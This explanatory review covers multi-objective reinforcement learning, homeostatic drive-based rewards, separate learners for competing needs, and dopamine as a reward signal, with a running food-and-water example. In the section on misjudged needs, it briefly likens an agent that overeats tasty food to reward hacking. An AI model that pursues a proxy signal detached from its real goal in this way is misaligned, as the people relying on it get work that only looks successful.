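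An agent might have gathered 6 units of food and no water by noon, with a choice between (3, 3) and (0, 6) for the afternoon. Judged on the afternoon alone, the first option scores 3 and the second scores 0. But the first brings the day's total to (9, 3) and the second brings it to (6, 6), so the second is better. The Q-learning update assumes that the best way to continue doesn't depend on what the agent has already collected, which is true when rewards are summed but not under this rule.

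The usual fix is again to add memory, so that the agent keeps running totals and applies the rule to those totals plus the expected future reward. This makes the learning problem larger. If the agent can hold 0 to 10 whole units for each of two needs, every situation has 121 versions, one for each combination of totals.

Randomness in the environment causes another problem, which the running totals don't solve. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows by example that these methods may then fail to find the policy with the best averages. In the food-and-water case, suppose that on half of all days a flood leaves the agent with only the orchard, and on the other half it can choose between the river and the marsh. Choosing the river gives an average of (5, 5) over all days, while choosing the marsh gives (7, 2), so the river is better by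 the worse-average rule. But on a day when the agent has the choice, its estimates are (0, 10) for the river and (4, 4) for the marsh, so the agent picks the marsh under the same rule. To choose correctly, it would have to account for what it gets on flood days.

Policy-search methods avoid both problems by adjusting the policy as a whole and scoring complete runs or long-run averages. Hayes and colleagues note that these methods can optimise any utility function directly. However, the methods generally produce policies that randomise, which is a drawback in the medical case.

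### Lexicographic learning with slack

Under a strict order of priority, a lower goal matters only when options tie exactly on the higher goals, which is rare. Slack solves this by letting the agent give up a limited amount of the first goal to gain more of the next.

If water comes first, the agent finds the action with the most expected water and rules out every action whose expected water is lower by more than the allowed slack. Of the rest, it takes the one with the most expected food. When it updates its food estimates, it must assume it will keep choosing this way, because otherwise it would count on food from actions it has ruled out.

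With no slack, the agent goes to the river. With a slack of 6, the marsh also qualifies because its 4 units of water are within 6 of the river's 10, and the agent picks it for its food. With a slack of 10, all three plans qualify and the agent goes to the orchard. So this rule can select the marsh without randomising, but only if the designer chooses a suitable slack, which still means deciding how much water to give up for food. Small losses also add up over time, so an agent that gives up one unit of expected water at every step can lose up to 1/(1 − γ) units in total, or ten when γ is 0.9.

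Hayes and colleagues trace slack to a 2015 planning algorithm. Shakerinava and colleagues note that the algorithm's convergence proof assumes some slack on each objective, and they cite later lexicographic learning algorithms that have convergence results.

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compares a lexicographic method with a weighted sum for steering a frozen robot policy, one that no longer learns. The best weight depended on the size of the steering steps. A weight of 1 was best at a step size of 8, but its score fell to 55.6% at 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked with the largest steps but did worse with the smallest. The lexicographic method used one setting throughout and matched or beat the best fixed weight at every step size. The researchers claim no significant advantage in average success, only that their method is less sensitive to its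 settings and more repeatable.

### Constraints with an adjustable penalty

In constrained learning, the agent maximises one reward while keeping others within limits. A common method uses a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. For an agent that should gather as much food as possible while averaging at least 3 units of water, it works like this:

1. Train the policy for a while to maximise food + λ × water, where λ is the multiplier.
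2. Measure how much water the policy gathers on average.
3. If the average is below 3, raise λ. If it is above 3, lower λ, but never below 0.
4. Repeat.

At any moment, the agent is learning from an ordinary weighted sum. The separate water measurement is used to set the weight, so the designer can specify a limit in units of water instead of guessing the weight.

The three plans also show how this can become unstable. The orchard scores 10, the river 10λ and the marsh 4 + 4λ. While λ is below 1, the orchard is best and yields no water, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the river is best and yields far more water than necessary, so λ falls. The policy keeps switching between the two. If each adjustment is proportional to the distance from the limit, λ rises by 3 parts after an orchard round and falls by 7 after a river round, so about 70% of rounds go to the orchard. That is the best mixture under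 the constraint, but it exists only as an average over training. An engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets an agent that gathers either no water or no food.

In the dissertation *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) reports that penalty methods often satisfy constraints only weakly or oscillate in this way, and develops other algorithms for constrained learning partly for this reason.

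### Preparing for many possible weights

An agent that applies a fixed formula to a vector of rewards still pursues a single objective. A reader made this point in response to *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an AI safety essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert. The reader still saw advantages in keeping the vector, because people can inspect it and can change the formula while the agent is running.

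Multi-policy learning is designed for the second of these. It prepares behaviour for many possible weights before anyone chooses among them. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes algorithms that learn a set of separate policies from those that train one policy that takes the weights as an input.

The simplest way to build a set of policies is to run an ordinary learner repeatedly with different weights. More efficient versions reuse what earlier runs learned and search for the weights at which a new policy would help most. To train a single weight-conditioned policy, the algorithm typically draws random weights for each episode, feeds them to the network along with the agent's observations, and uses the same weights in the update. Experience gathered under one set of weights can also help train the policy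 for others.

The number of policies a set needs depends on how the objectives conflict. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, distinguish three cases. If the objectives agree, one policy is best for all weights. If the front is a straight line, the two policies at its ends are enough. If the front bulges outwards, the set also needs policies in between. In the running example, the orchard and the river are therefore enough to cover every weighting, but if there were also a marsh worth (6, 6), the set would have to include it.

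Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely mixtures of a few base policies reproduce the best behaviour for other weights. In a small environment, the average error fell from 0.186 with 3 base policies to less than 0.001 with 21. For a simulated hopping robot, the error fell only from 0.443 with 3 to 0.231 with 15. A small set of base policies may therefore leave sizeable errors in harder tasks.

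Wang's result on the amount of data is more encouraging. In the worst case, the data needed to find a near-best policy for every weighting grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives, and the number of states caps this growth. Going from 2 objectives to 100 would roughly triple the data needed, compared with a fiftyfold increase under earlier guarantees. The proof assumes a finite environment, known reward functions and a simulator that can try any action in any situation. It does not cover the computing needed to work out and store the policies.

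### How quickly agents adapt

Abels and colleagues tested adaptation in Minecart, a simulated mining game. An agent that sees only images drives a cart from its base to five mines, collects two kinds of ore and returns to sell them. Its reward has three parts, one for each ore and one for fuel, and the weights on these parts act as prices. In one test, the researchers drew new random prices every 50,000 steps. In another, prices drifted towards a random target over ten episodes, then began drifting towards another.

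They measured regret, the gap between the best possible return at the current prices and the return the agent got. An agent that is slow to adapt builds up regret each time the prices change. The table gives average regret per episode over the last 250,000 steps, for agents that also kept a memory of varied past episodes to learn from.

| Agent | Sudden changes | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Relearns for the current prices | 0.207 | 0.319 |
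| Stores a set of separate networks | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| One network with prices as input, vector values | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| One network with prices as input, scalar values | 0.253 | 0.267 |

After sudden price changes, the weight-conditioned network with vector values had about a third as much regret as the agent that had to relearn. The relearning agent also used vector values, but it trained only for the current prices, so, like a scalar agent, it had no policy ready when they changed.

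The scalar network in the last row received the prices as an input but still did no better than relearning after sudden changes. Most of the difference between it and the vector network seems to come from the vector values, although the two networks were also trained differently. The vector network always trained on the current prices as well as an earlier set, while the scalar network trained only on randomly chosen prices it had already encountered. When the researchers trained a vector network in the scalar network's way, its regret after sudden changes was 0.102, compared with 0.068 for the original vector network and 0.253 for the scalar network.

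Storing separate networks worked well when prices changed suddenly but failed badly when they changed gradually. Under gradual change, no network had time to learn accurate values before the prices changed again, and the algorithm discarded good new policies in favour of old ones whose values it had overestimated.

More recently, *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar benefits on harder tasks. The researchers trained a policy on many weightings, then gave it 1,000 updates on weightings they had held back. On all six tasks, the pretrained policy beat one trained from scratch for 1,000 updates, both with and without its own extra updates. The comparison doesn't count the earlier training, which is worthwhile only if the weightings change often enough.

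AMOR illustrates that balance on a real robot. Alegre and colleagues trained a policy for a two-legged robot on seven rewards, such as accurate leg positions and smooth movement. Training took about five days, but they could then change the weights and see the effect on the robot immediately. Tuning the weights for a double pirouette took about one day, and they had to vary during the movement, favoring velocity at the start and smoothness at the end. A fixed-weight policy would have needed a new training run for every setting. Such runs converge faster than AMOR's, but AMOR would still save time for an engineer who expects to try more than a few settings.

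### What the extra flexibility costs

Training an agent to handle many reward weightings can make it worse at any one of them. Alegre and colleagues found that AMOR earned less total reward than a fixed-weight policy, though they expected the gap to narrow with more training. De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared scalar and multi-objective PPO on Tetris, Snake and a team battle game, training 30 agents of each type per game. The scalar agents tended to perform better, while the weight-conditioned agents covered a wider range of trade-offs.

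An agent may also fail to respond to its weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues ran the conditioned agents with 30 different weightings and calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return. In Tetris, the three correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87, and in one demonstration the agent began rotating pieces much more often when the researchers changed its weights halfway through a game. In the battle game, the correlation for destroying towers was only 0.06. In Snake, the correlation for eating the remains of other snakes was −0.66, so a higher weight generally led the agent to eat fewer of them. Standard measures of multi-objective performance did not reveal these failures because they mostly assess the range and quality of the results, not whether each result matches the weights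 that produced it.

Some training shortcuts can cause similar failures. *On Preference Coverage Collapse* examines a method that replaces the weights the agent was supposed to follow with the trade-off it achieved. Early in training, a simulated hopping robot falls over within a few dozen steps, so the trade-offs it achieves are all alike. The value network then trains mostly on a narrow cluster of weights.

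Someone also has to choose the trade-off, and the weights are hard to interpret because they depend on the units of each reward. If an engineer switches from measuring water in litres to millilitres, the same weight counts for a thousand times as much. Smith and colleagues list this calibration of objectives as an unsolved problem. Alegre and colleagues had to rescale their seven rewards, using earlier work as a guide, before the weights were useful.

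Users don't necessarily have to set the weights themselves. Hayes and colleagues describe methods that infer a utility function from a user's comparisons of pairs of outcomes. In another method, the user picks a target, such as 6 units of food and 4 of water, and the agent mixes its policies to get as close as it can on average. The user can revise the target after seeing what each policy achieves.

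A second network can also set the weights while the agent is running. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot carrying loose loads. The network changes the weights less often than the robot acts, and its training penalises abrupt changes to prevent unstable switching between priorities. Alegre and colleagues added a similar network to AMOR. A simulated humanoid's average joint error was 10.02 degrees with equal weights and 9.55 degrees with the network. They trained the network on a single reward that scored how closely the humanoid's motion resembled the recorded human motion it was copying.

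## How do agents with internal drives turn many needs into motivation?

In most reinforcement learning, a designer chooses the reward. Animals have no designer, so a theory of animal motivation has to explain what makes an outcome rewarding. In 1943, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a need is a gap between the body's actual state and its best state, that this gap creates a drive to act, and that an outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive.

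Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it left several facts unexplained. People work for money, which doesn't reduce any bodily need by itself. Animals often eat before they are short of energy. Food delivered into a vein isn't rewarding, although it meets the need.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived Hull's theory by combining it with reinforcement learning. They kept his idea that reward is a fall in drive, and gave that reward to an agent that learns value functions. Such an agent can learn to value things that don't reduce a drive themselves, such as money. A light that predicts food gains value in the same way as a promising position in the middle of a Go game, though neither is itself rewarded.

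### One number from many levels

The agent has several internal variables, such as its levels of food and water, and each has a set point, the level at which the variable should be kept. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as a measure of how far the variables are from their set points:

drive = (|gap₁|ⁿ + |gap₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = drive before the event − drive after it

The exponents n and m are free parameters. When both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance to the set points. To match animal behaviour, Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and m larger than 1. For example, when n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the gaps.

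Suppose the set points for food and water are (5, 5). An agent at (1, 4) is very hungry and slightly thirsty, with gaps of 4 and 1. Its drive is √(256 + 1), or about 16.03. The table shows the reward for one unit of food or water in this state and two others.

| Food and water levels | Drive before | The agent gets | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 16.03 | 1 food | 9.06 | 6.98 |
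| (1, 4) | 16.03 | 1 water | 16.00 | 0.03 |
| (1, 1) | 22.63 | 1 food | 18.36 | 4.27 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 1 food | 1 | −1 |

The same unit of food can give a reward of 6.98, 4.27 or −1. It is worth less when the agent is also very thirsty, because the large water deficit dominates the sum. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with competition between needs in animals, where a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

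The agent tracks many internal variables but still receives a single number as its reward. The reward function combines the needs into that number before the agent learns anything, but the importance of each need changes with its current level. The agent therefore has to observe its own levels, because otherwise the same food would seem to earn different rewards at random.

If the agent's state includes the levels, the reward is an ordinary Markov reward, because the levels store all the history it depends on. We could model the diner who wants salad after soup the same way, with an internal variable that records whether the diner has recently had soup.

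A reward of this kind can also lead the agent to choose the marsh, which no weighted sum of food and water can do. If the agent starts the day at (1, 1), the marsh adds 4 units of each and brings it exactly to its set points, for a reward of 22.63. The orchard takes it to (11, 1), which is 6 units too much food and 4 too little water, for a reward of about −16.8. The river is equally bad, so choosing between the orchard and river by coin flip doesn't help. Even if surplus food did no harm, the orchard would earn only 6.63.

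### Why drive reduction leads to stability

An agent that is rewarded for reducing its drive might seem to have a reason to let the drive rise, so that it can earn more by reducing it again. Keramati and Gutkin prove that this doesn't pay if the agent discounts later rewards. Call the starting drive D₀ and the drives after each step D₁, D₂ and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

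Each later drive appears twice, once as a loss and once, a step later, as a discounted gain. Collecting the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so it can raise the return only by lowering the sum in the second bracket, which is the total discounted deviation from the set points. Maximising reward is therefore equivalent to minimising this deviation.

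Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term vanishes, so the return is the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. Suppose two agents start with a drive of 16, which eating reduces to zero. One eats at once, and the other stays at 16 for two steps before eating. When γ is 1, both earn 16. When γ is 0.9, the first still earns 16 but the second earns 12.96.

Keramati and Gutkin see this as a reason for animals to discount the future. Their argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the reward at each step were instead the negative of the agent's current drive, an agent with a fixed lifespan would prefer to eat early even without discounting.

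When the agent is at its set points, D₀ is 0, so by this formula its return from then on can be at most 0. Later rewards only make up for earlier losses. The reward favours staying near the set points while the agent is alive, but doesn't by itself make a longer life better than a shorter one.

A learning agent also has to avoid fatal states without learning from experience that they are fatal. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agent tends to do this because it starts by moving at random, so it usually turns back before going far, and it learns that steps away from the set point are punishing. They simulated 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each, starting 30 units from the set point. On average the agents settled at the set point, and none strayed more than 61 units from it. But if a deviation of 50 had been fatal, some could have died, so an animal would probably need inborn caution as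 well.

### Caution and anticipation

The shape of the drive function makes the agent avoid risk. Suppose its water is at the set point and its food level is 1, four units below the set point, so its drive is 4², or 16. Two units of food for certain would reduce the drive to 4, for a reward of 12. A coin flip between nothing and four units provides the same amount of food on average, but the reward is either 0 or 16, for an average of 8. The agent prefers the certain amount because the first units of food reduce its drive more than the last.

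Skalse and Abate's results showed that this kind of caution is difficult to build into a Markov reward when the agent's situation doesn't include what it already has. Here the food level provides that information. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent learned to prefer a compartment that supplied energy steadily over one that supplied the same average amount less predictably.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) also describes these agents as averse to losses. The formula makes a loss count for more than an equal gain. From a food level of 3, gaining a unit gives a reward of 3 and losing one gives a reward of −5. However, Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their model doesn't reproduce people's different attitudes to risk for gains and losses. Below the set point, its agents always avoid risk, whereas people often gamble to avoid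 a loss.

An agent that minimizes its total drive over time can act before a need arises. Suppose a bell means that its body temperature is about to fall by 2 degrees, and the drive is the square of the temperature gap. If the agent does nothing, the drive is 0 and then 4. If it first warms itself by 1 degree, the drive is 1 and then 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the totals are 3.6 and 1.9, so warming up early is better even though it increases the drive at first.

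Hull's theory could not explain this anticipatory behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. When Keramati and Gutkin put simulated agents in a similar situation, the agents learned to start warming up at the cue.

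They also predict that animals can learn deliberate actions for this purpose, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. A rival theory, allostasis, treats anticipation as a reflex. Yoshida and colleagues add that variables may affect one another, so the best path can temporarily make one of them worse. In a fever, for example, a higher temperature helps the body fight infection, so both temperature and immune activity return to normal sooner.

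### When the agent misjudges its needs

Hull's theory still couldn't explain why food delivered into a vein isn't rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a meal's effect from taste and other sensations in the mouth, without waiting to measure it, and calculates the reward from this estimate. Food that the animal cannot taste would therefore have an estimated effect of zero and give no reward.

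The paper supports this with an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water. When a new key delivered water to the mouth, the animals switched to it and later stopped as their thirst faded. When the new key delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, they never switched to it. Yet the total amount of water, by either route, determined when the animals were sated. Reward and satiety therefore seem to depend on different signals, and the model reproduces both results.

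This explanation's proof of stability holds only if the estimates are right on average. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the appeal of saccharin, which contains no calories, to an overestimate of its effect. They also model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward, which makes the simulated agent eat past its set point and settle at a higher level. This is close to reward hacking, because the agent scores well on a signal that no longer measures what its body needs.

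Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a matching regulatory system in the body, and they leave social rewards and novelty as a challenge. Yoshida and colleagues discuss proposals to extend the theory, including one that treats a person's financial goals as set points. Extending it this way makes it more general but harder to test, since a researcher could propose a set point for almost anything a person pursues.

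### Merging the needs early or late

An agent can also keep its drives separate until it chooses an action. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. Moving to a square raised each level by the amount of that resource there. The agent could see only the nearby squares and its own levels, and it had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

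The first agent was a single neural network trained on reductions in the combined drive, which was calculated with the same exponents as in the food-and-water example. The second had four smaller networks, one for each need. All four received the same observations, but each learned only from reductions in its own drive. The agent added up the four networks' values for each action and chose the one with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so neither had an advantage in size.

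The researchers first varied how long the agents explored. Each agent began by acting at random and gradually reduced its random actions to 1%, over a period of between 1 and 10,000 steps. The single-network agent did better when this period was longer. The four-network agent did about equally well with any period, and with almost no random exploration it matched or beat the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need makes the agent explore in ways that help it learn about the others. When the agent goes to find water, the food network also learns about the places it passes through.

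In the second test, with 50 runs of each design, the four-network agent reached stable levels sooner, while the single network overshot its set points at first. At step 15,000, the researchers fixed one of the internal levels at 20, far higher than either agent had experienced. The four-network agent kept its other three levels stable, but the single network's were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

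These results favour late merging, but the two agents had slightly different goals. With these exponents, each separate drive is the square of its gap. At food and water levels of (1, 4), a unit of food gives the food network a reward of 7, and a unit of water gives the water network a reward of 1. If water is at 1 instead of 4, the food network's reward for a unit of food is still 7, whereas the reward for that food under the combined drive falls from 6.98 to 4.27. The four-network agent therefore lacks the competition between needs that Keramati and Gutkin built into their formula.

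This difference matters most in the test with the fixed level. A level of 20 is 15 above its set point, and 15⁴ is 50,625, which far outweighs the other gaps in the combined drive. If a unit of food raises the food level from 1 to 2 while the other two levels are at their set points, the single network would receive a reward of 7 before the change but only about 0.39 afterwards. The food network would receive 7 in both cases.

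So the single network may have failed partly because of its reward formula, rather than because one network handled all the needs. Training a single network on the sum of the four separate rewards would help distinguish these explanations, but the 2022 paper doesn't include that comparison.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*PNAS*, 2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested the idea in more environments. Agents with a separate learner for each need again explored without outside prompting and coped better with changing environments. They also kept their levels stable as the number of conflicting needs grew. The researchers attribute the last two advantages to this exploration and to more efficient internal representations. They suggest that similar pressures may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

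### Learners that each expect to be in charge

Adding action values this way is a form of Q-decomposition. Ordinary Q-learning estimates each learner's values as if that learner chose every later action, so the sum of the estimates is too high wherever the learners' best later actions differ.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent can be paralysed when it has a separate learner for each need and each learner values actions as if it alone will control later choices. They compare this to the story of a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose. In a simple version, the agent can eat, drink or wait, and the episode ends once it has eaten or drunk. Eating is worth 1 to the food learner and 0 to the water learner, and drinking is the reverse, so each has a total value of 1. Waiting is worth γ, the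 discount factor, to each learner, because each calculates its value as if its own need will be met on the next step. The total value of waiting is therefore 2γ, so the agent waits forever if γ is above 0.5.

Waiting scores strictly higher than either alternative, so the agent can't escape by choosing at random between equal options, as the donkey could. If the agent could eat and then drink, eating would score 1 + γ and the trap would disappear. The trap remains in many navigation tasks, however, because moving towards one goal takes the agent away from others. Laroche and colleagues give the example of an agent with fruit in three directions and a wall in the fourth. When γ is above 0.5, the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

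The error can also lead to a wrong choice without stopping the agent. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, describe a two-step task with two juices of equal importance. The best plan that starts by going left is worth 3.5, and the best that starts by going right is worth 4.5, but adding up the separate values gives 5 for both. Amounts such as these would produce those figures:

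| First move | Options at the second step | Best option, at half a point per unit | Sum of the separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 units of juice 1, or 3 of juice 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 |
| Right | 1 unit of juice 1, or 9 of juice 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 |

The sum counts both options at the second step, but the agent can take only one.

One remedy is to plan less far ahead. Laroche and colleagues prove that in certain tasks, where no reward is negative and the agent can undo every move, there is no trap if the discount factor γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is 1/3, so a reward ten steps away carries almost no weight.

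Another remedy is for each learner to estimate the value of what the agent will actually do. Sarsa, a standard alternative to Q-learning, does this by updating with the action the agent takes next. The separate values then all refer to the same policy, so adding them is valid. Laroche and colleagues call their version empathic planning, because each learner accounts for the whole agent's future choices. They prove that it reaches the best overall policy if every learner can observe the full situation.

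They tested these methods in a simplified maze game where a player earned 1 point per fruit and lost 10 for touching a ghost. Ordinary Q-learning got stuck when γ was high. With a low γ it scored well, but its results became very unstable with added noise. A third method, in which each learner assumed that future actions would be random, was too cautious near the ghosts because a random player would often walk into them. Empathic planning scored well and tolerated noise, even though the proof didn't apply because its learners saw only part of the game.

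Mahajan and Seymour identify a weakness in methods that evaluate the agent's actual behaviour. When priorities change, so does the behaviour, and this alters every learner's estimates. If an agent spends a long time pursuing juice 2, it revises its values for juice 1 as if it will keep ignoring juice 1. Those values are wrong once juice 1 becomes important again. In their simulation, a Sarsa agent's estimates became unstable as priorities repeatedly switched. This could be a serious problem for an agent with internal needs, since its priorities change whenever it eats or drinks.

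They propose soft Q-learning, in which the agent pays a penalty for departing from a default policy, such as choosing at random. Ordinary Q-learning values a situation by its best available action. The soft version uses a smoother estimate:

soft value = τ × log(average of e^(Q/τ))

Here Q is the value of an action, the average is over the actions of the default policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two actions have values of 7 and 0, and the default policy picks each half the time. The soft value is about 6.3 when τ is 1 and about 4.1 when τ is 10, compared with 7 in ordinary Q-learning. The agent also chooses its actions partly at random, in a way that matches these estimates, so it no longer assumes that its future choices will be better than its current ones.

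With this change, an agent can learn values for each juice separately and combine them into an exactly optimal policy. The estimates also stayed stable in the simulation with changing priorities. But the policy is exactly optimal only if the designer combines the rewards with a similar smooth formula, not a weighted sum. When τ is small, that formula gives a number close to the larger of the two rewards, which suits an animal that will be satisfied with either juice better than one that needs both food and water. Mahajan and Seymour report that soft Q-learning also does better than ordinary Q-learning when the rewards are added, and they cite theoretical guarantees for that case.

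Dulberg and colleagues' four-network agent summed Q-values, but its results are compatible with the flaw in that method. They set the discount factor γ at 0.5, where the single network did best, and in the example with three pieces of fruit, the trap appears only when γ is above 0.5. A task that required longer planning would be a harder test. Separate learners could also explore better and learn faster at first, even if their summed values lead to a worse policy in the end.

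### Needs that include someone else's

An agent's drive can also include the needs of another agent. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested whether such a drive leads an agent to help. They based their simplest task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Only one agent, the possessor, has access to food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to the other agent, the partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent is fed. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

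The researchers compared four versions of the possessor. The first was concerned only with its own energy. The second could also observe the partner's energy. The third couldn't observe it, but half of the partner's drive counted towards its own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The fourth had both the observation and the coupled drive.

Helping appeared only in the two versions with the coupled drive. The possessor that only observed its partner rarely shared, and its episodes stayed short. The possessor with the coupled drive but no observation passed food very often, apparently because it could not tell when the partner was hungry. With both, it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

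Yoshida and Man had predicted that observation alone would fail. Eating is always best for the energy of the agent with the food, so knowing about its partner gives it no reason to do anything else. Nor does the end of the episode, because a drive-based reward doesn't include any value for a longer life in itself. The experiment therefore confirms that a signal can inform an agent without motivating it. It is weaker evidence about how concern for others could arise, since the researchers built that concern into the reward.

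Sharing also depends on the weight of 0.5. Over one step, passing food to a hungry partner reduces drive by that weight times the difference between its levels at low and high energy, but it also gives the possessor a 10% chance of an increase equal to the full difference. By this rough calculation, a possessor with high energy would stop sharing if the weight were below 0.1.

The same pattern appeared in two larger tasks. In one, the agent with food had to carry it along a row of five squares to its partner. In the other, both agents moved freely around a field, and hunger or accidents could immobilise them. Agents with coupled drives learned to bring food to a partner that could no longer move, while agents that only observed each other's needs did not.

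In these tests, the simulation gave each agent direct access to the other's internal state. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) also removed this access in the sharing task and the row of squares. Each agent instead displayed an "emotional expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network produced from the agent's energy level. The possessor learned to infer its energy level from its own expression, then applied the same method to its partner's.

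In the row of squares, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the possessor used its partner's expression only as information, about 2,150 when the inferred need entered its drive, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when it used the expression in both ways. The method relies on both agents expressing the same need in the same way, which the researchers justify by comparing them to animals of one species. An agent that misread its partner would be reducing a need the partner didn't have.

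Pairs in this task survived for 1,100 to 1,650 steps on average even when the possessor used an untrained, random decoder, although the results varied widely. Yoshida and Man suggest that the pairs may have survived this long because energy was continuous in this task, since the effect did not appear in the simpler task, where energy was only high or low.

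## Do animal brains learn from a single reward signal?

In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an animal combines its many needs into a single reward and learns from that. If brains work this way, dopamine most likely carries this signal. A small group of cells deep in the brain releases dopamine across many other regions. For about 30 years, the leading account has been that these cells broadcast one learning signal, but recent recordings fit that account less well.

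### One error, sent widely

According to the classic account, dopamine signals the reward prediction error, which is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. Learning algorithms use the same quantity, in a form that also counts changes in the animal's prospects:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the value of the situation the animal was in, and V(s′) is the value of the one it has just entered. The bracketed term in the Q-learning update has the same form but uses the values of actions instead of situations.

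Suppose a light always comes on just before a drop of juice worth 10, and ignore discounting. At first the juice is unexpected, so the error is +10 when it arrives. Once the animal has learned that the light is worth 10, the juice causes no error. The +10 error now occurs when the light comes on, because nothing predicted the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −10.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described this pattern in macaque monkeys in 1997. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fitted it. Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017), in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, write that with enough training the response moves to an earlier cue that predicts the first one. They also note that a macaque has fewer than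 200,000 dopamine neurons, but that the branches of these neurons reach the frontal cortex and all of the striatum, a region that helps animals learn and choose actions. So few neurons with such a wide reach seem well suited to broadcasting one number.

The error also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a tone is then added to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the tone because the food is no longer a surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons during this kind of test. The rats did learn about the added cue, which is good evidence that the dopamine signal causes learning.

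### A common scale of value

An animal can learn about juice, fruit and safety from a single error signal only if its brain measures them all on one scale. Dopamine responses roughly fit this description. Alikaya and colleagues report that these responses grow with the size and probability of a reward, shrink with delay, and follow a monkey's preferences between types of reward. In one study, researchers used monkeys' choices between gambles to work out how much each extra amount of juice was worth to them, and the average response of 17 dopamine neurons closely followed those values.

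Researchers have found similar signals in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The researchers used these choices to calculate an exchange rate between the juices. Some neurons tracked the value of the chosen juice on that scale, whichever juice it was. Others tracked the value of only one juice, or its taste. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Levy and Glimcher, 2011) describes brain scans of hungry and thirsty volunteers choosing between gambles. Partly separate networks responded to the value of food and of money, but one prefrontal area represented both on the same scale.

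In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that brains compute economic values by default. Researchers infer value from choices, so anything else that varies with choice, such as attention, can look like a value signal. Animals may also choose consistently without using values, by following simple rules of thumb or learning directly which action to take in each situation.

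Hayden and Niv's objection is strong against inferring a common scale from brain activity that merely correlates with choice, but weaker against a single teaching signal. An animal that learns its policy directly still needs something to strengthen some actions and weaken others, and in standard algorithms a scalar reward does that. Hayden and Niv could therefore be right about how animals choose even if one reward signal trains them.

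### Exchange rates that change with need

An animal can compare places on a common scale even if the relative weights it gives food and water change. Suppose a thirsty animal gives water a weight of 0.8 and food a weight of 0.2. The river then scores 8, the marsh 4 and the orchard 2. If the weights reverse after it drinks, the orchard scores 8 and the river 2.

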